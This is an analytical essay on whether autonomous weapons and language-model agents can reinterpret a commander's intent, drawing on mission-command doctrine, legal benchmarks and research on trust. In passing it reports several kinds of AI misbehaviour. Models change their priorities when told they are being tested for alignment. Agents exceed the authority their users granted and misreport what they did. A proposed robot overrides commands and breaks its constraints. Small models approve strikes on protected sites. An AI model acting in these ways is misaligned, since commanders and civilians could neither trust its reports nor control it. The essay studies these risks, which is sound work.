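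The 80 percent figure for the soldier may be too high. On the stricter count, Shattuck's company commanders matched their superior's intent only 34 percent of the time, though some may have noticed a change and still chosen an action the superior did not want. If soldiers noticed only 34 percent of lapses, the break-even point would rise from 0.019 to about 0.044. The soldier's advantage over the weapon depends partly on training, not only on being human.

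A more general result supports the same conclusion. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) asks when a person should delegate to an AI system whose values may differ from their own. It proves that a person willing to delegate any decision needs an agent they trust completely and whose values and beliefs are almost identical to theirs. For a particular kind of decision, though, a badly aligned agent can be the right choice if it is accurate enough. The proofs assume that both parties weigh outcomes consistently, which a target profile does not do. The distinction is still relevant to weapons, because one that watches a patch of sky for two minutes faces one kind of decision, while one that stays over a road all day may face dozens.

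Herrmann and colleagues add that a capable agent meets problems its principal would never have faced, which complicates the table. A commander may send a weapon 200 kilometres behind enemy lines, where no platoon could go. The alternative is then no attack at all, so the weapon cannot be defended on the grounds that a soldier would have done slightly worse.

### Adding up deaths

Many people will object to the whole exercise because the table measures a badly aimed strike and a pointless killing on the same scale. It also allows a good record on ninety-nine missions to offset a disaster on the hundredth, although the weapon's accuracy elsewhere does nothing for the family killed on the bridge.

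The law is largely consistent with this. The ICRC allows a commander to consider several strikes together when they form part of one attack, such as strikes on the separate radars of a single air-defence system. When the strikes are unrelated, the commander has to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike against its own military advantage, so a good average across the strikes doesn't make an unlawful one lawful. The ICRC's earlier report *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* similarly calls for a close connection between what the user intends and what the weapon does "in a specific attack".

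The objection does not rule out all comparison. Commanders must also choose the feasible means that keeps civilian harm lowest, and they can hardly do so without estimating the effects of each. The ICRC itself argues that this duty may sometimes require a weapon that a human can stop. A model like this can therefore help a commander choose between two lawful options, but its reliability depends on the weights assigned to each outcome. If attacking after the purpose has lapsed is given a weight of 10 rather than 1, because such an attack usually hits a crowd, the break-even point falls from 0.019 to about 0.002.

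Defenders of fixed-rule weapons can accept all this and reply that limits can replace judgment where little can change. If p is practically zero, nobody needs to notice a lapse. The economic theory of delegation also uses limits. In Holmström's *On the Theory of Delegation*, one of its founding works, the superior fixes a set of permitted decisions and the subordinate chooses among them. In Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's laboratory experiment, managers and workers wanted the same project in three situations and opposite projects in a fourth. Managers who delegated removed more of the workers' options as the fourth became more likely. A commander who sets tighter limits on a weapon in a crowded area is doing much the same.

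According to the ICRC, armies typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and a human supervises nearly all of them in real time. The ICRC wants a treaty to make such limits compulsory. The treaty would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The legal status of these objects is likely to stay the same between the weapon's activation and its strike, whereas a requisitioned civilian lorry can become a protected object again within the hour.

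Mines show how the reply can fail. In 1907 states agreed that certain naval mines had to become harmless once the user lost control of them. In 1996 they adopted fencing, monitoring and time limits for mines on land. A year later most states decided that such measures were not enough for mines triggered by people, and banned those mines. Such limits protect civilians only if armies follow them, and a mine can stay active after the army that laid it is gone.

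Another weakness of limits on the type of target is that they keep the target's legal status stable, but the commander's purpose can still change. A ceasefire at 0300 makes an attack on a tank at 0400 a disaster, even though the tank is still the right type of target. Only a limit on time helps with that. SIPRI (2020), a Stockholm peace research institute working with the ICRC, warned that autonomy puts more distance "in time, space and understanding" between the decision to use force and its consequences. A short mission in a small area reduces the distance in time and space, and leaves less to misunderstand.

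For weapons that nobody can supervise, the ICRC asks for a mechanism that stops them when they no longer serve the purpose they were launched for. A fixed-rule weapon can meet that requirement only with a timer or some other preset signal, and a timer's setting depends on the commander's guess about when the purpose will end. At the bridge, that guess was two hours late. To do better, the weapon would have to detect for itself that the purpose had ended, though not perfectly. In the illustration, at p = 0.05, a weapon that noticed half of all lapses would do as well as the soldier.

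## Whether a machine can reinterpret intent when circumstances change

Critics of autonomous weapons often say flatly that a machine cannot reinterpret its commander's intent. That is true of the munitions circling over the colonel's bridge. But it is a claim about what machines can do, so people can test it. Testing is easier once reinterpretation is broken into steps, because a machine may manage some of them and fail at others. When the brigade got away early, the captain at the bridge had five things to do:

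1. Notice that an assumption behind the order had failed. A patrol found the brigade's road empty.
2. Recover the purpose. The bridge was closed only so that the brigade could escape.
3. Find another course, such as leaving early or letting a lone truck pass.
4. Check that course against the limits, including the rules of engagement and what other units were relying on.
5. Act, hold fire or report.

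The munitions failed at the start because they had no way to detect that the brigade had gone. A better machine might detect that and still fail later, for example by pursuing trucks outside its area.

### Intelligent disobedience

Roboticists have worked on a similar problem. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that robots working alongside people should sometimes refuse instructions, as a guide dog does when its handler tells it to walk into traffic. The robot starts with standing goals, such as keeping the handler safe. It works out what the handler wants at the moment, infers how the handler plans to get it, and checks whether that plan fits both the handler's current goal and the standing ones. If not, the robot can propose an alternative, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the command.

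A guide robot that infers its handler's plan comes close to mission command. Suppose the handler tells it to take the next turn. The turn is safe, but the route leads to a crossing that the handler cannot manage. A robot that only screened commands for danger would obey, while Mirsky's robot would suggest another route to the destination before taking the turn. Under Sonnenberger's test, a subordinate must similarly look past the task to what the commander wanted it to achieve.

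A guide robot has its handler beside it, though, so the two can settle most conflicts by talking. A weapon whose communications are jammed can't consult anyone. And when a guide dog disobeys, it usually stops, so a mistaken refusal delays the handler by a minute. Mission command also requires subordinates to take new actions, which can go wrong in many more ways than a refusal. Mirsky's paper proposes a line of research and does not report on a working system.

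### What three kinds of machine can do

Some fixed-rule weapons recognise targets with a trained image classifier, software that has learned from labelled pictures to tell a truck from an ambulance. At the bridge, a classifier might recognise people among the trucks, and a rule could then make the munition hold fire. That would address one failed assumption, but the classifier would not detect the brigade's early departure, because an enemy truck looks the same whether or not the brigade has gone.

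A language-model agent is a large language model, software trained on vast amounts of text, connected to tools for collecting information and acting on it. Engineers can give it the colonel's order in plain words, including the order's purpose.

| Step | Fixed-rule weapon | Weapon with an image classifier | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a failed assumption | Only by a preset signal | Only if the change is visible and its training covered it | Yes, if the news reaches it |
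| Recover the purpose | No | No | Often, if the order states it |
| Find another course | No | No | Yes, of varying quality |
| Check the limits | Only programmed ones | Programmed ones, plus protected objects it recognises | Large models usually, small ones much less often |
| Act, hold or report | Attacks when conditions are met | Can also hold fire when unsure | Can choose among all three |

The last column describes what such agents can do at least some of the time. There is much less evidence on how reliably they do it.

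### Language-model agents as interpreters of intent

The ethicist Davidovic opposes using language-model agents in much of the kill chain, the sequence that runs from finding a target to striking it, but gives one of the strongest accounts of what they can do. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) contrasts them with older software, whose programmers had to anticipate every goal. A commander could tell an agent in the middle of an operation that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage, and the agent might then search the camera feeds for a scrap of blue that matches the hostage's clothes. An agent told to "maintain air superiority over sector 7" would divide the job into sub-goals and reorder them when a new aircraft appeared on radar. If a communications blackout made some sub-goals pointless, it could drop them and write others.

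The agent would also decide when to consult a human. Programmers can write explicit rules for that, but Davidovic points out that the language model would still interpret the rules.

On this account, agents take over both initiative and interpretation, which Davidovic thinks makes them unfit to analyse intelligence or manage battles when lives are at stake. If the agent keeps reworking the commander's intent, neither that intent nor the developer's can explain why a strike hit one target and not another. Having a human approve the strike does not help much. Davidovic compares that human to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because a police officer left out the suspect's alibi, a case where the officer's omission explains the charge better than the prosecutor's signature does.

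Under mission command, however, the subordinate is supposed to take over initiative and interpretation. The lieutenant who left the bridge standing at 0600 also reworked the captain's intent. Davidovic's objection would apply to the lieutenant too, unless it depends on the lieutenant being human and able to supply the missing human judgment. The objection is therefore mainly an argument for human control and does not show that machines interpret badly.

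Davidovic does not show that language models interpret intent well. The hostage and air battle examples are imagined. They are modeled on Lattice, Anduril's battle-management software, but Davidovic finds no public evidence that Lattice runs on a language model. Still, the Pentagon wants software that would let people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language, and its Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for it in January 2026.

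Engineers have proposed or built parts of the process. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes that a language model read a written order, extract the intent of commanders one and two levels up, and infer tasks that the order leaves out. That works best when the order states the higher purpose, but Klein found that commanders often omit it. Another complication is that Australian doctrine, as Hepworth and colleagues quote it, defines intent as an operation's "purpose, method and end state". Software that treated all three as equally binding would keep using a method that had stopped working.

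*From Intents to Actions* (2026) describes software for mobile phone networks that uses two small language models. One translates an operator's plain-language intent into a form that optimising software can use. The other monitors the network's performance, revises the requirements when the network cannot meet them, and explains why in words. Both can run on the limited computing power of 4G and 5G radio equipment, so revising an intent does not always require a huge model. But the network's failures show up as numbers, and a bad revision may only slow somebody's connection.

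According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), language-model agents that receive an ambiguous message may also invent the missing details or read a prohibition as an instruction. In an intent statement, the prohibitions are the anti-goals, which commanders seldom write down. An agent that took "don't fire on the crossing while civilians are on it" as an order to fire would be more dangerous than a munition with no access to the colonel's intent.

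### Ramos's argument

Ramos, who led the Ranger platoon at Khost, doubts that better software will solve the problem. "AI computes; it does not judge," he writes. He describes a street in a ruined city, where a child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and someone at an upstairs window may be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot. Soldiers read such scenes through context and social cues, while software compares pixels with patterns from its training and produces probabilities. He rejects the view, which he attributes to former Google chief Eric Schmidt and others, that more data and computing power will close the gap.

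His sentence may be a prediction that machines will choose worse than soldiers in such a street. People can test that, provided they compare the machine with real soldiers, who also shoot the wrong people, as his own platoon did. Or he may mean that even a machine's right answer would not count as judgment, because of how the machine reached it. No test could refute that claim, but it also gives no reason to expect the machine to make the wrong decision about the bridge.

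The legal scholar Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, objects that critics compare these weapons with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately and thinks rationally. In a reply, Marta Bo disputes the opposite claim, that autonomous weapons will hit their targets more accurately than any human has. Heller's objection applies less to Ramos than to most critics, because Ramos bases his case on his own mistake. He still needs evidence that a machine given the same reports would have done worse.

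Ramos allows that autonomous weapons may work in "low-clutter environments" such as high altitude and the open ocean. This exception makes sense for identifying targets, the subject of most of his examples, but less sense for reinterpreting intent. A bomber is easy to recognise in a clear sky, but a missile could still strike it ten minutes after a ceasefire began.

### What the tests measured

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test so far. It tested nine language models on tactical decisions in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Experts in military law turned principles such as proportionality into checklists, and three language models used these to score the answers. The compliance score measures how often a model respected a legal limit when one applied.

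| Model | Compliance with the law of war |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% |
| Three large models with downloadable weights | 75.6–82.2% |
| Three small models | 31.0–38.5% |
| The same small models, compressed to 4 bits | 7.5–14.5% |

The weakest small model, Llama-3.2-3B, broke the law on 69 percent of the occasions when it could have, even before compression. Small models often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas with no sign of recognising that these were protected. The best models mostly made subtler mistakes, such as misjudging whether an attack was proportionate. Models that mentioned more of the relevant limits also complied with more of them, so Li and colleagues conclude that most violations came from failing to recognise that a limit applied.

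The results also give some support to Ramos's street example. Claude Opus 4.6's tactical decisions scored 0.94 out of 1 for quality in open terrain but 0.80 in cities, and every other model's score fell too.

All three judging models were among the nine tested, so they may have favoured answers like their own, although the checklists limited their discretion. Each scenario asked a model to recommend what to do in a situation, with no earlier order that had gone out of date. The scenarios therefore tested whether models could find a course of action and check its limits, but hardly tested whether they could notice that a commander's assumption had failed.

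Knowing the rules is easier than reinterpreting intent. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about American military law, rules of engagement and ethics regulations. One question was what limits an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians, and the right answer combines the rule of proportionality with a duty to take feasible precautions. Average scores ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 percent, and the models did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of prisoners.

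Even a fairly small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, scored 90.9 percent. The small models in WARBENCH were different and even smaller, so the comparison is rough, but the gap between 90.9 percent and less than 40 is very wide. When a question mentions 15 likely civilian deaths and offers three answers, the model doesn't have to notice the civilians itself, whereas an agent over a bridge would have to recognize unprompted that the people on it matter.

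In an older experiment on longer chains of decisions, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulations of an air conflict among six countries. In each, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, choosing from 30 possible actions that included strikes on a hospital and a refugee camp. At least one country struck a civilian target in 16.7 percent of the runs with Gemini-2.5, about a third of those with GPT-4o and 66.7 percent of those with LLaMA-3.1. Newer models have replaced all three, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. But the expected civilian deaths per strike on civilian or dual-use targets also rose, from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. Asking a model a single question cannot reveal that drift, which matters for a weapon that searches for hours and makes many decisions in a row.

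Researchers have tested more recent models mainly on decisions that governments make. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, played a national leader and rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. Each model rated each scenario ten times as written and ten times with the added sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", for a total of 12,800 ratings.

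The added sentence cut average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 of the 20 models, while with it, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12. Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were deceiving anyone. But the sentence changed nothing about the war, and if an agent's priorities can move that easily, its test answers give a commander weak evidence of how it would rank the brigade's escape against the lives of refugees at a real bridge.

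*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tested eight leading models on nuclear policy and found that their choices often varied between runs of the same question. The models most inclined to escalate were also among the least consistent. Neighbouring units would find such a subordinate hard to work with because they could not predict whether it would move or stay in position.

### What fits on a jammed weapon

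The six models that did well in WARBENCH ran in data centres. A jammed drone cannot reach a data centre and can use only the computer it carries. Li and colleagues approximated such a computer with a gaming laptop whose graphics processor has 16 gigabytes of memory and draws about 150 watts, a heavy load for a small drone's battery.

Memory is the main obstacle. A model consists largely of numbers called parameters, which normally take up two bytes each, so a model with four billion parameters needs about 8 gigabytes. Qwen3.5-397B, one of the large models in WARBENCH, has 397 billion parameters and needs nearly 800 gigabytes. Engineers can compress each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte, but the model would still need about 200 gigabytes, more than twelve times what the laptop's graphics processor has.

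Compressing Llama-3.2-3B to 4 bits also cut its compliance score from 31.0 to 7.5 percent. The compressed small models still took 17 to 20 seconds on average to decide and met a five-second limit in fewer than 15 percent of scenarios. But speed matters less for reinterpreting intent than for taking a shot. At the bridge, the brigade left an hour before the lone truck appeared, so a circling munition would have had plenty of time to reassess its orders.

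Small models can do much better on a narrow job. In *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) ran four such models, compressed to 4 bits, on a desktop computer without using a graphics processor. The models directed simulated drones and ground robots guarding a checkpoint. For each command, the software gave the model the three most relevant rules, then used the same model to check the answer. Gemma-2B, the smallest of the four, succeeded every time and took 4.17 seconds on average. In one example, a user orders every robot to the east gate, and the system declines because a rule requires at least one at each gate.

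Compression therefore need not ruin a small model's performance if the software supplies the right rules when the model needs them. But somebody had to write those rules in advance, as they would a detailed order. The tasks were also milder than the colonel's. When an unknown vehicle approached, the system could send a ground unit to check who was inside, or tell the occupants to stop or leave.

Jamming cuts a munition off from other people's reports as well as from the large model. The captain learned from a patrol and a soldier of the rear guard that the brigade had gone. A jammed munition would have to fly off and check the brigade's road itself, and the road may lie outside its permitted area. It could not report or ask for advice until the link returned, so it could only act or hold fire. Software at headquarters would have both the reports and the large model, but a human officer would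 be there too.

Language models can already revise a goal when its conditions fail, so some machines can now reinterpret intent. Nobody has shown that a small armed drone can do this when jammed, and the results for small models suggest that most could not yet do it safely. Ships and large unmanned aircraft can carry bigger computers, and small models may well improve, so this limit may not last.

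### Reinterpreting too freely

A machine that can depart from its orders may do so when it should not. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent handled a delegated task in a way its user did not expect. They found 4,367 posts describing such failures and sorted the failures into 23 types, including exceeding the authority the user had granted and misreporting what the agent had done. Most of those posts came from three programming forums, and people tend to post about memorable mishaps, so the numbers do not show how often agents fail.

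A follow-up study of 73 experienced users is more worrying for commanders, because the failures the users rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. These users were mostly judging software whose work they could inspect on their own screens. Mittal and colleagues also cite research in which users regretted delegating after an agent overstepped its authority, even when the result was good. The panzer generals' superiors, by contrast, largely forgave overreach that succeeded.

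Mirsky's scale of robot autonomy shows how little can separate initiative from overreach. For a robot with full autonomy inside fixed constraints, intelligent disobedience means breaking a constraint. The example is a warehouse robot that smashes through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. Most people would approve. But the same reasoning would also permit an armed drone to leave its assigned area to chase a tank, and there might be a village outside that area.

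Even rare overreach can cancel the benefit of detecting that a purpose has lapsed. With the invented numbers from the comparison between the soldier and the weapon, including a 5 percent chance that the purpose lapses, a weapon that never detects a lapse has an expected loss of 0.055, and one that detects half of them has an expected loss of 0.030. Suppose the second weapon also wrongly infers, in a share *f* of the missions where nothing has changed, that its purpose requires something else, and attacks a target it should have left alone, at a loss of 1. Its expected loss then rises by 0.95*f*, which cancels the gain of 0.025 when *f* reaches about 2.6 percent.

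If the mistaken weapon could only hold fire, and a missed attack counted as a loss of 0.1, *f* could rise to about 26 percent before the gain disappeared. Permission to hold fire is therefore much safer to give a machine than permission to choose new targets. But soldiers in the brigade may die if the munitions wrongly let a column of trucks through, and a machine that may only hold fire has only the more cautious half of disciplined initiative.

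### Shattuck's test for a machine

Nobody appears to have published a test that gives a machine a commander's order, confronts it with a surprise, and compares its response with what the commander wanted, as Shattuck did with company commanders. The closest discussion, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026), collects 240 documented testing practices, mostly American, British and NATO, and finds no accepted criterion for telling sound adaptation from drift away from the assigned goal. Developers have not solved how to test the underlying models either, and the paper points to failures in their own evaluation programs that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026.

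Richard and colleagues imagine software that reorders priorities across several levels of command. It might do so because of new intelligence or because it misread the commander's intent, and the resulting orders could look identical. They also cite a benchmark that changes the goal partway through a conversation. Models with high overall success on it could still be slow to recover from the change. The benchmark is easier than Shattuck's test, where nobody told the company commanders what the new situation required.

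Shattuck's method would not be hard to adapt. A colonel could give the bridge order to an agent and to several captains, then send them all the same report that the brigade has left or that the enemy has found the ford. To meet Stewart's objection, the colonel would write down the preferred response and other acceptable ones beforehand. Some reports should describe no important change, to catch agents that abandon a sound order.

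Testers would also need to separate understanding from luck, as Shattuck did. Changing one fact at a time would be more reliable than asking the agent for its reasons because, as Chupilkin notes, a model's explanation can omit what affected its answer. An agent that lets the truck cross because the brigade has escaped should stop the truck if the brigade is still on the road.

Unlike Shattuck, a tester could run the same case thousands of times, on the computer that the weapon will carry and without telling the agent that it is being tested. But a good result would not stay valid indefinitely because, as Richard and colleagues point out, an agent that stores what it has seen can behave differently than it did in the test, even if nobody has changed its software.

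## Trusting a subordinate and relying on a machine

If an agent handled the bridge order well on ten thousand simulated nights, the colonel would know more about its behaviour than about the behaviour of any captain in the battalion. Most armies would still think something was missing, because their doctrine bases mission command on mutual trust. That is the only principle on which Bunker ruled machines out entirely, and Hepworth and colleagues agreed with him.

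### Trust in both directions

A colonel who sends a captain to the bridge trusts the captain to choose sensibly once the order no longer fits. The captain also has to trust the colonel, mainly not to punish honest mistakes. Pulling the company out at 0430 may turn out to be a mistake, and a captain who expects to be punished for it will stay until 0600 as ordered. The Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues describe therefore treats trust as mutual. Under that doctrine, trust rests on competence at the assigned task, and commanders must make it safe for subordinates to use their initiative.

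Officers build this trust through shared training, acquaintance and reputation. They know what the other person has learned, and they have seen how that person behaves when tired or wrong. If they have never served together, somebody they know can vouch for the newcomer. None of this guarantees that a subordinate will understand the commander's intent. In Shattuck's experiment, company commanders who had served longer under their battalion commander matched his intent no better than the others.

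Commanders also trust subordinates who have not yet earned it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes parents who lend a teenager the car partly in the hope that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible. A colonel may let a new lieutenant lead a patrol for the same reason. Engineers can improve a machine with data from its mistakes, but showing confidence in it does not make it more careful.

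### What trust adds to reliance

To rely on something is to plan on the assumption that it will happen. Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what that is. Annette Baier, whose 1986 account writers still debate, wrote that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". People may be disappointed when an alarm clock they rely on fails, but if a friend promised to wake them and forgot, the friend let them down.

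*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, a philosophy paper, criticizes later writers for dropping Baier's middle term, being let down, and making betrayal the mark of trust. The middle term is useful for armies because it covers a captain who loses the bridge through carelessness, which lets the colonel down but is not a betrayal, as selling the plan to the enemy would be. A munition that dives on the wrong truck has neither let anyone down nor betrayed anyone.

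Baier thought that trusting people, unlike merely relying on them, means counting on their goodwill, either toward you or toward what you have entrusted to them. Russell Hardin replaced goodwill with the trusted person's own interest in keeping the relationship going. Others prefer moral integrity, which better explains how people can trust strangers. Some theorists require no particular motive. On their "risk-assessment" view, trusting someone just means judging that the risk of relying on them is low, so a colonel could trust a munition and a captain in the same sense.

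According to the encyclopedia, the more closely people monitor and constrain someone, the less they are trusting that person. A captain may resent a colonel who calls every ten minutes, but a machine can't resent being monitored, so a commander has every reason to monitor it as closely as possible. When jamming prevents this, the commander depends on whatever grounds for confidence existed before launch.

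### Whether reliability is enough

The conditions in the argument for delegating to machines include proven competence but not trust. If delegation also requires trust in Baier's sense, the list is incomplete and no machine can qualify. If it requires only reliability, the competence condition already includes that.

The case for reliability is that refugees on the bridge need whoever or whatever controls the weapons to hold fire, and their survival does not depend on whether decency or software is the reason. Much military research now defines trust in terms of reliability. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, treats trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, and notes that the Pentagon has adopted a similar definition. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons*, an article on military ethics, argues that unreliability should limit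 how, when and where armies use such weapons, but does not support a blanket conclusion about all of them.

Reliability describes how often something succeeds in a known kind of situation, but mission command exists for situations that nobody foresaw. The colonel has no record of how the captain behaves when the enemy finds a ford. But the colonel knows that the captain cares about the brigade and does not want to kill refugees, and so can expect a tolerable decision. Someone's motives are therefore evidence of how they will act in situations their record does not cover.

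Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, accept that one kind of human trust depends only on predictability or reliability, and so can apply to all sorts of artifacts. The weapons they discuss in their slides *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System* are harder to trust in this way, because they respond to changes in context and plan beyond a local goal. The more freely a weapon does this, the less a commander can predict its next actions from its past behaviour.

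Other critics think motives matter for their own sake, and that only someone who can feel the weight of killing should have the authority to kill. The philosopher Robert Sparrow makes a related point in Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, an Army War College podcast. He says that computers will not be "wracked by regret" and cannot explain to a grieving relative why a son came home in a body bag.

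Armies do not make goodwill a condition of delegating. A colonel who takes over a battalion on Monday may have to fight on Tuesday with captains who are strangers, some of whom want medals above all. The colonel does know that they went through the same schools and probably share an ordinary reluctance to kill a child. That is a good deal to know, but much less than Baier's account requires. Philosophers have also objected to that account, arguing that people can trust strangers without presuming their goodwill and that a well-meaning person may still be unreliable.

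Reliability seems enough for a mine on the ocean floor, where tests can cover nearly everything likely to happen. If a weapon may reinterpret its orders, the commander also needs some reason to expect it to behave well in situations where it has no record. With people, that reason comes from what the commander knows of their motives and upbringing. Engineers might provide a different reason for machines, for example by showing that a model keeps the same priorities across very different situations. They still have work to do before they can show this, because in Chupilkin's study a single added sentence rearranged the models' priorities.

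Diplomats have mostly avoided the question of trust by concentrating on human control. In *Reconciling Trust and Control in the Regulation of Autonomous Military Systems*, McFarland (2022) finds the idea of relying on trust in a system "almost absent from regulatory discussions".

### Over-trust and under-trust

People can trust a machine too much or too little. Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the machine performs. Suppose a targeting aid recognises trucks correctly 95 percent of the time by day and 60 percent at dusk. A calibrated operator usually accepts its advice at noon and checks it at dusk. An operator who accepts all its advice trusts it too much, which researchers call automation bias, and one who ignores it at noon trusts it too little, which they call algorithm aversion.

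Trusting a machine too little or too much can kill. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Over-trust is harder to correct by improving the machine. The paper cites a review which found that people made more errors from over-trust with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Sparrow adds that telling operators to check a machine's information achieves little if they no longer practise the skills needed to check it.

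Kahn and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on this with a military sample. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

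| In the easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to follow wrong advice, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to follow right advice, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets were clearly less prone to over-trust than the public, and the gap remained when Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores. The control matters because the cadets scored 77 percent in practice against the public's 52 percent, and people who are guessing have more reason to take advice.

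The result on under-trust deserves less weight. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only advice that contradicted a first answer, but their total of 516 cadet trials is close to the roughly 524 expected if they had counted every easier round with AI advice. If they did, many of the apparent rejections came from cadets who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of cases) than when told it was still being tested (4.6 percent), with little difference between human and machine advisers. Testing made almost no difference to the public. Future officers may therefore accept a test record in place of knowing the adviser. The cadets gained nothing by doing so in this experiment, because the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of the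 testing described.

Other research is much less encouraging. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites evidence that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time even when these are demonstrably wrong. Part of the difference may be that the cadets committed to an answer before they saw any advice, while an officer who sees the machine's answer first has not yet formed a judgment to defend.

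More senior officers are wary of machines that act alone. In October 2023, Lushenko asked nearly 100 officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to rate their trust in AI-enabled weapons and equipment during an imagined large war (*Trust but verify*, Lushenko 2024). Each officer read nine descriptions that varied at random in purpose, precision, autonomy, casualties and other features. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those that shared control with a human. It was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.47 for those that killed the most civilians. Full autonomy reduced trust further when the purpose was a strike.

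Even so, the average of 0.59 is on the trusting side of the midpoint. But it includes harmless jobs such as relaying messages, and the officers rated descriptions rather than depending on a machine.

Lushenko and Sparrow also surveyed American cadets about future war, including "minotaur" warfare, in which an AI directs human soldiers. In the podcast, Lushenko says their research found that cadets can be trained to trust such arrangements about as much as they now trust AI used for strategic decisions. Kahn and colleagues cite that survey, along with later work by Lushenko, as evidence that military respondents may trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about how it should be used and overseen. Adam Henschke, the third speaker on the podcast, points out that trusting a machine is different from the machine being trustworthy. If training can raise cadets' trust without changing the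 machine, it can also lead them to trust the machine too much.

Experience also seems to affect trust. Michael reports a survey in which troops who direct air strikes from the ground considered drones riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, though those with more drone experience were more likely to prefer them. Human crews fly these drones remotely, so the troops were not judging a machine's decisions. Some may also have sought out drones because they already liked them.

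### The same fault in every copy

A colonel who has come to trust one captain has learned little about the next, because people differ. Copies of a weapon run the same software, so they are easier to know but can also all fail together.

Suppose a hundred captains each have an independent 2 percent chance of misreading a certain kind of scene. If all of them meet it on the same night, about two will misread it on average. The chance that none does is about 13 percent, and the chance that ten or more do is below 1 in 10,000. Suppose instead that a hundred munitions have the same 2 percent average but share a fault that, on a given night, affects either all of them or none. On 98 nights in 100 none goes wrong, and on the other two all hundred strike the wrong target.

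Real cases fall between these extremes. Munitions scan a scene from different heights and angles, so a fault may affect only some of them. Captains share faults too, since they learn from the same manuals and hear the same rumours. But a commander who judges the two groups by their average error will miss the difference in how often their errors happen together, and a hundred wrong strikes in one night could destroy a town or start a war.

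Deception makes this worse. An enemy who captures one munition can try decoys on it until something works, then use the same decoy against the whole fleet. The enemy might hide tanks this way, or make a school bus look like a rocket launcher. Captains also fall for tricks, but they differ in what makes them suspicious, so a trick that fools one may not fool another.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat describe a similar danger, which they call "algorithmic monoculture", in the software that advises commanders. They argue that shared AI architectures reduce the diversity of thought people need to recognise novelty and deception. Their argument is mainly theoretical. An army could reduce the danger by buying several different systems, but it would have to test each one. It can also correct every copy of a system with a single update, which it cannot do with captains, but the update will not reach munitions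 already in the air and jammed.

### What a test record can replace

Testing a weapon has a great advantage over getting to know a subordinate, because what an army learns from one copy applies to the others. An army can also run 300 tests, which is more decisions about whether to kill than a colonel could watch a captain make. A weapon that strikes wrongly on 1 percent of missions has only about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 independent tests without an error, so a clean run is good evidence that the true error rate is below 1 percent.

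This reasoning works only if real missions resemble the tests. Suppose one mission in ten involves something the testers never tried, such as refugees walking among army trucks, and the weapon makes an error in 30 percent of those. If its error rate on the other missions is 1 percent, the overall rate is 3.9 percent, and more than three-quarters of the errors come from conditions that no test covered, so running more of the same tests would not reveal the problem.

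A captain's record has gaps too, since most of it comes from peacetime exercises. The colonel fills the gaps by assuming that skill carries over between problems. That assumption is less safe with a machine, so the commander needs to know which conditions the testers covered and whether the mission will stay within them. *Trust in AI*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that good performance alone cannot earn trust, and that armies also have to change their command structures, culture and leadership.

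### Without fear, fatigue or revenge

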